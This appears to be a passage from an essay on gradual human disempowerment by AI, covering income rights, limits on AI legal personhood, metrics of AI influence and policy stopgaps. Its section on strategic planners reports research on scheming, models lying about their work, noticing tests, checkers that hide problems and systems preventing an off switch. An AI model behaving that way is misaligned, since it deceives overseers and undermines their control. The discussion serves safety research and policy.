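Some courts have gone further and said that people have a right to an income because they are human. In 2010 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that human dignity entitles people to enough money for a decent minimum standard of living. Two years later it found that the benefits for asylum seekers, which hadn't risen since 1993, were far too low. The government had little practical reason to treat asylum seekers well, since they couldn't vote and faced tight limits on working, but it raised their benefits because the court told it to.

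That is encouraging evidence that rights can protect people the state doesn't need, although German judges and officials still came from a society that needed most of its citizens. A government that no longer needed anyone might ignore its courts. Amodei has proposed two rules that would make this harder. Autonomous weapons would have to respond to court orders and legislation, and governments could not use them at home. Governments would therefore still need soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders, to use force against their own citizens.

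Kulveit and colleagues also suggest restricting what AI systems may own. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that prevent the state from recognising AI as a legal person. Such laws inconvenience almost no one today because few people want AI systems to own property. They would stop wealth from passing formally to AI, but not from passing to a few human owners.

### Measuring the loss of influence

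Governments find it hard to respond to a problem they don't measure. When the Great Depression began, the United States had no official figure for national income. In 1934 the economist Simon Kuznets reported to the Senate that national income had fallen by more than half in three years, and governments have relied on such figures ever since. Kulveit and colleagues want similar measures of how much influence people and AI each have over the economy, culture and the state.

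For the economy, "Gradual Disempowerment" proposes measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, the proportion of major company decisions that AI mostly makes, and how much money AI spends without supervision. No national statistics office appears to publish any of these. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI, but a business that uses it to fix spelling gives the same answer as one that lets it choose suppliers.

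Anthropic's Economic Index comes closer to measuring delegation, because it separates conversations in which people work with Claude from those in which they hand over a task. The share of conversations in which users handed over a complete task rose from 27% in late 2024 to 39% in August 2025. The index covers only one company's products, and Amodei says governments could collect data that Anthropic can't.

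For culture, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much of what people read and watch comes from AI, and how many people have close relationships with it. The marketing firm Graphite estimated in 2025 that AI wrote about half of new English-language articles on the web, but found that people had written 86% of the articles that ranked in Google's search results. The second figure is a better measure of influence, since people mostly read what they can find. On relationships, a 2025 survey by the non-profit Common Sense Media found that 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion.

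"Gradual Disempowerment" proposes tracking how complex laws are, what role AI has in drafting and applying them, and whether elections and other democratic procedures still change what governments do. Researchers have studied some of these, but mostly only once. In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared 1,779 policy proposals with opinion polls and found that average Americans had almost no independent influence on which ones the government adopted. Critics replied that average and rich Americans usually want the same thing, which makes their influence hard to separate. Repeating such a study every few years could show whether citizens' influence was falling, even if its starting level remained in dispute.

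Metrics could also mislead. The labour share was falling long before language models, so it is a poor signal of AI's effects. If governments rewarded companies for keeping people in charge of decisions, companies would have a reason to record more decisions as human. Cigna, for example, could have recorded its 1.2-second reviews that way.

In 2025 one of the co-authors of *Gradual Disempowerment* published a list of research projects, several of which he thought a capable undergraduate could advance in 10 to 20 hours. They include:

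- studying how power moved during earlier changes in technology and society
- asking what property rights and similar foundations of society depend on, instead of assuming that they will hold
- simulating hundreds of AI agents to see how ideas spread among them and whether they can escape a bad situation together
- describing a good future with advanced AI, then working out what the world would have to look like in two or three years to reach it
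- designing AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them.

A commenter doubted that the last project would help much, because better tools for people would probably come from more capable AI in general, which would then replace those people anyway. The author agreed that full automation was likely eventually, but thought a longer period in which people and AI did better together would be valuable, since it would give people more time to act while they still had bargaining power.

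### Measures against strategic planners

Much AI safety research aims to prevent scheming, in which an AI system hides its real aims from the people who could correct it. In 2025, OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research trained the o3 model to avoid covert actions such as lying about its work. In their tests, the share of runs with such actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. The model also became more likely to notice that it was being tested, which may explain part of the improvement.

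Other proposals would limit how far ahead AI systems plan. In a 2024 article in *Science*, Michael Cohen and colleagues argued that governments should stop companies from building very capable agents that plan over long periods, because no test could safely show that such an agent was harmless. In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers proposed a method that rewards an agent for each step only if the step looks sensible to an overseer at the time. Because later outcomes don't affect the reward, training doesn't encourage long schemes that the overseer wouldn't understand.

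The table compares what such measures do in the two kinds of case.

| Measure | If an AI system plans against people | If no AI system does |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for scheming | May catch it before release | Find nothing, while people still lose work and influence |
| Limits on long-term planning | Make lasting resistance much harder | Keep some people in demand as planners |
| An off switch | Works unless the system can prevent its use | Works, but people may depend too much on the system to use it |
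| Taxes on automated tasks | Have little effect on the system | Weaken firms' incentive to replace people |

Solving scheming would not have prevented any of the harms described earlier. Robodebt used a fixed rule, the pricing programs had no hidden goals, and a perfectly honest AI could still take over all the loan officer's work. Kulveit and colleagues therefore say that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is "not sufficient".

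Preventing scheming might even speed up delegation. Suppose that in the two-firm game, fear of being deceived by its AI raises each firm's cost of delegating to 5.5, so both firms keep oversight. If researchers then make AI reliably honest and the cost falls to 3.5, each firm does better by delegating, whatever the other does. Customers would benefit from the honesty, but the firms would have one less reason to keep people involved.

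These measures still help because influence-seeking systems might emerge from training, and their opposition could make a loss of control permanent, as Clarke warned. Tests for scheming also matter to organisations that use AI to check other AI, because a checker that hides problems is worse than no checker. People can rely on AI for advice about their own loss of influence only if they have good reason to think the advice is honest.

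### Remedies that need AI to plan well

Limits on AI planning would conflict with some of the remedies. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that represent people's interests and can keep up with the AI systems that companies and governments use. If tenants wanted a delegate to negotiate with landlords who also use AI, it would have to pursue the tenants' goals for months, predict the landlords' offers and prepare for a refusal. A strategic planner needs many of the same abilities. The difference is that the tenants could redirect their delegate or switch it off.

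Giving everyone access to AI that plans well would leave ordinary people better off than allowing only companies and governments to have it, but it would also mean more systems that could cause serious harm if their training went wrong. Neither Kulveit and colleagues nor their critics have worked out how to get that benefit without the added risk.

Some tools for democracy need much less planning. In a study published in *Science* in 2024, Google DeepMind researchers had a language model read the views of small groups of British people on divisive questions and draft statements that each group might agree on. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. A parliament could use a tool like this to consult thousands of people in a day. The consultation would strengthen people's explicit influence only if the parliament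 acted on what they said.

### Why limits may only buy time

Kulveit and colleagues expect most limits on AI's influence to be stopgaps. The more a limit costs, the more companies and governments gain by getting around it. If some countries accept the cost and others don't, the most powerful economies may end up being those where people have the least influence. The co-author who listed the research projects similarly expects red tape to fail in the long run but considers it crucial in the short run.

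Kulveit and colleagues look for a lasting solution in research on what they call ecosystem alignment, or how to keep a society of people, institutions and AI systems serving people. They say this research still lacks a convincing picture of what success would look like. More direct democracy, for example, could give citizens more power over the state, but it could also let AI-made culture influence the state more by changing what citizens want.

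Stopgaps are still worth having if people use the extra time well. Rights and ownership, like oversight in the two-firm game, are probably easier to preserve than to restore. Alaskans could still write their dividend into the state constitution, because politicians need their votes and the state needs their work. They would have much less leverage if they waited until the state could manage without them.
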